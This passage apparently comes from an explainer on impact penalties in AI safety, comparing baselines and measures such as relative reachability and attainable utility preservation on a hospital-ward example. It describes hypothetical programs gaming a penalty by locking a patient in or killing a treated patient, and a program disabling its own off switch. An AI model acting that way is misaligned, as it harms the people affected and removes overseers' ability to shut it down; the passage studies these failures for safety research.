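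| Plan | Score with starting-state baseline | Score with inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Ana and let Ben leave | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Treat Ana and lock Ben in | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Treat Ana, kill her the next day and let Ben leave | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The starting-state baseline favours locking Ben in, because it penalises any change, including changes other people make. The inaction baseline favours killing Ana after collecting the reward for treating her, because she would have died if the program had done nothing. The sensible plan comes second in both columns, since one baseline penalises Ben going home and the other penalises Ana surviving. Reducing λ would not help, because the first three plans earn the same reward and any λ above zero ranks them in the same order.

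A *stepwise* inaction baseline avoids both results by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once Ana is recovering, she will live if the program does nothing, so killing her adds a second penalty. The sensible plan scores 8 and the other two plans that treat Ana score 6. But the stepwise baseline does not take into account how the present situation arose. If the program had given Ana a slow poison by mistake, her death would become part of the baseline and giving her the antidote would count as a change. The poisoner who could still warn her victim has a special duty to do so, which this baseline cannot represent.

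### Measuring the change

Counting every difference equally is crude, and researchers have proposed measures based on what the agent can still bring about. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced *relative reachability* in 2018. It penalises an agent for making possible states of the world harder to reach than they would be in the baseline:

d = average over states x of max(0, R(baseline, x) − R(outcome, x))

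where R is how easily the agent can reach x from its present position. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. Its penalty is the average change in how well the agent could achieve each goal, compared with doing nothing:

d = average over goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

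where Qᵢ is how well the agent could go on to achieve goal i. Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well.

The next table applies simplified versions of both measures to the ward. It treats each possible condition, such as Ana being alive or Ana being dead, as both a state and an auxiliary goal. Each counts as 1 if the program could still bring it about and 0 otherwise, and the penalties are totals rather than averages.

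| Change compared with doing nothing | Count of changes | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment saves Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An overdose kills Ana after she recovers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The program locks Ben in for a day | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The program eradicates the virus | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Relative reachability does not penalise saving Ana, because a living patient leaves more possibilities open than a dead one. But it does penalise eradicating the virus, because nobody could then bring the virus back. Neither measure penalises keeping Ben behind a locked door for a day, because the program can let him out afterwards. The measures contain no information about what is good for people, so each can penalise a welcome change or fail to penalise a harmful one.

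A program that disabled its own off switch would become better able to achieve almost any goal. Relative reachability does not discourage this. Attainable utility preservation does, because it penalises gains in ability, but it also penalises saving Ana for the same reason.

The town's original options show how much a penalty on change can distort scores. Compared with doing nothing, vaccination changes whether 80 + 12 + 5 = 97 people live or die. Plasma changes this for 91 people and isolation for 76. If a program earned 1 point for each outbreak death prevented and lost half a point for each of these changes, vaccination would score 80 − 48.5 = 31.5, isolation 76 − 38 = 38 and plasma 90 − 45.5 = 44.5. The immune man's death would incur the same half-point penalty as each life saved.

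Penalties of this kind have nevertheless worked in simulations. In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game whose patterns are easily disturbed. Their agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with only one randomly generated auxiliary goal.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi makes a version of the same penalty one of five separate objectives for an AI system that people can correct and shut down. He ranks the objectives lexically, with deference to people first, low impact fourth and the assigned task last, so a large reward for the task cannot outweigh a large side effect. But ranking low impact above the task can raise Kagan's worry about lexical priority again. Unless the measure ignores minor changes, doing nothing could be the only option the program is allowed.
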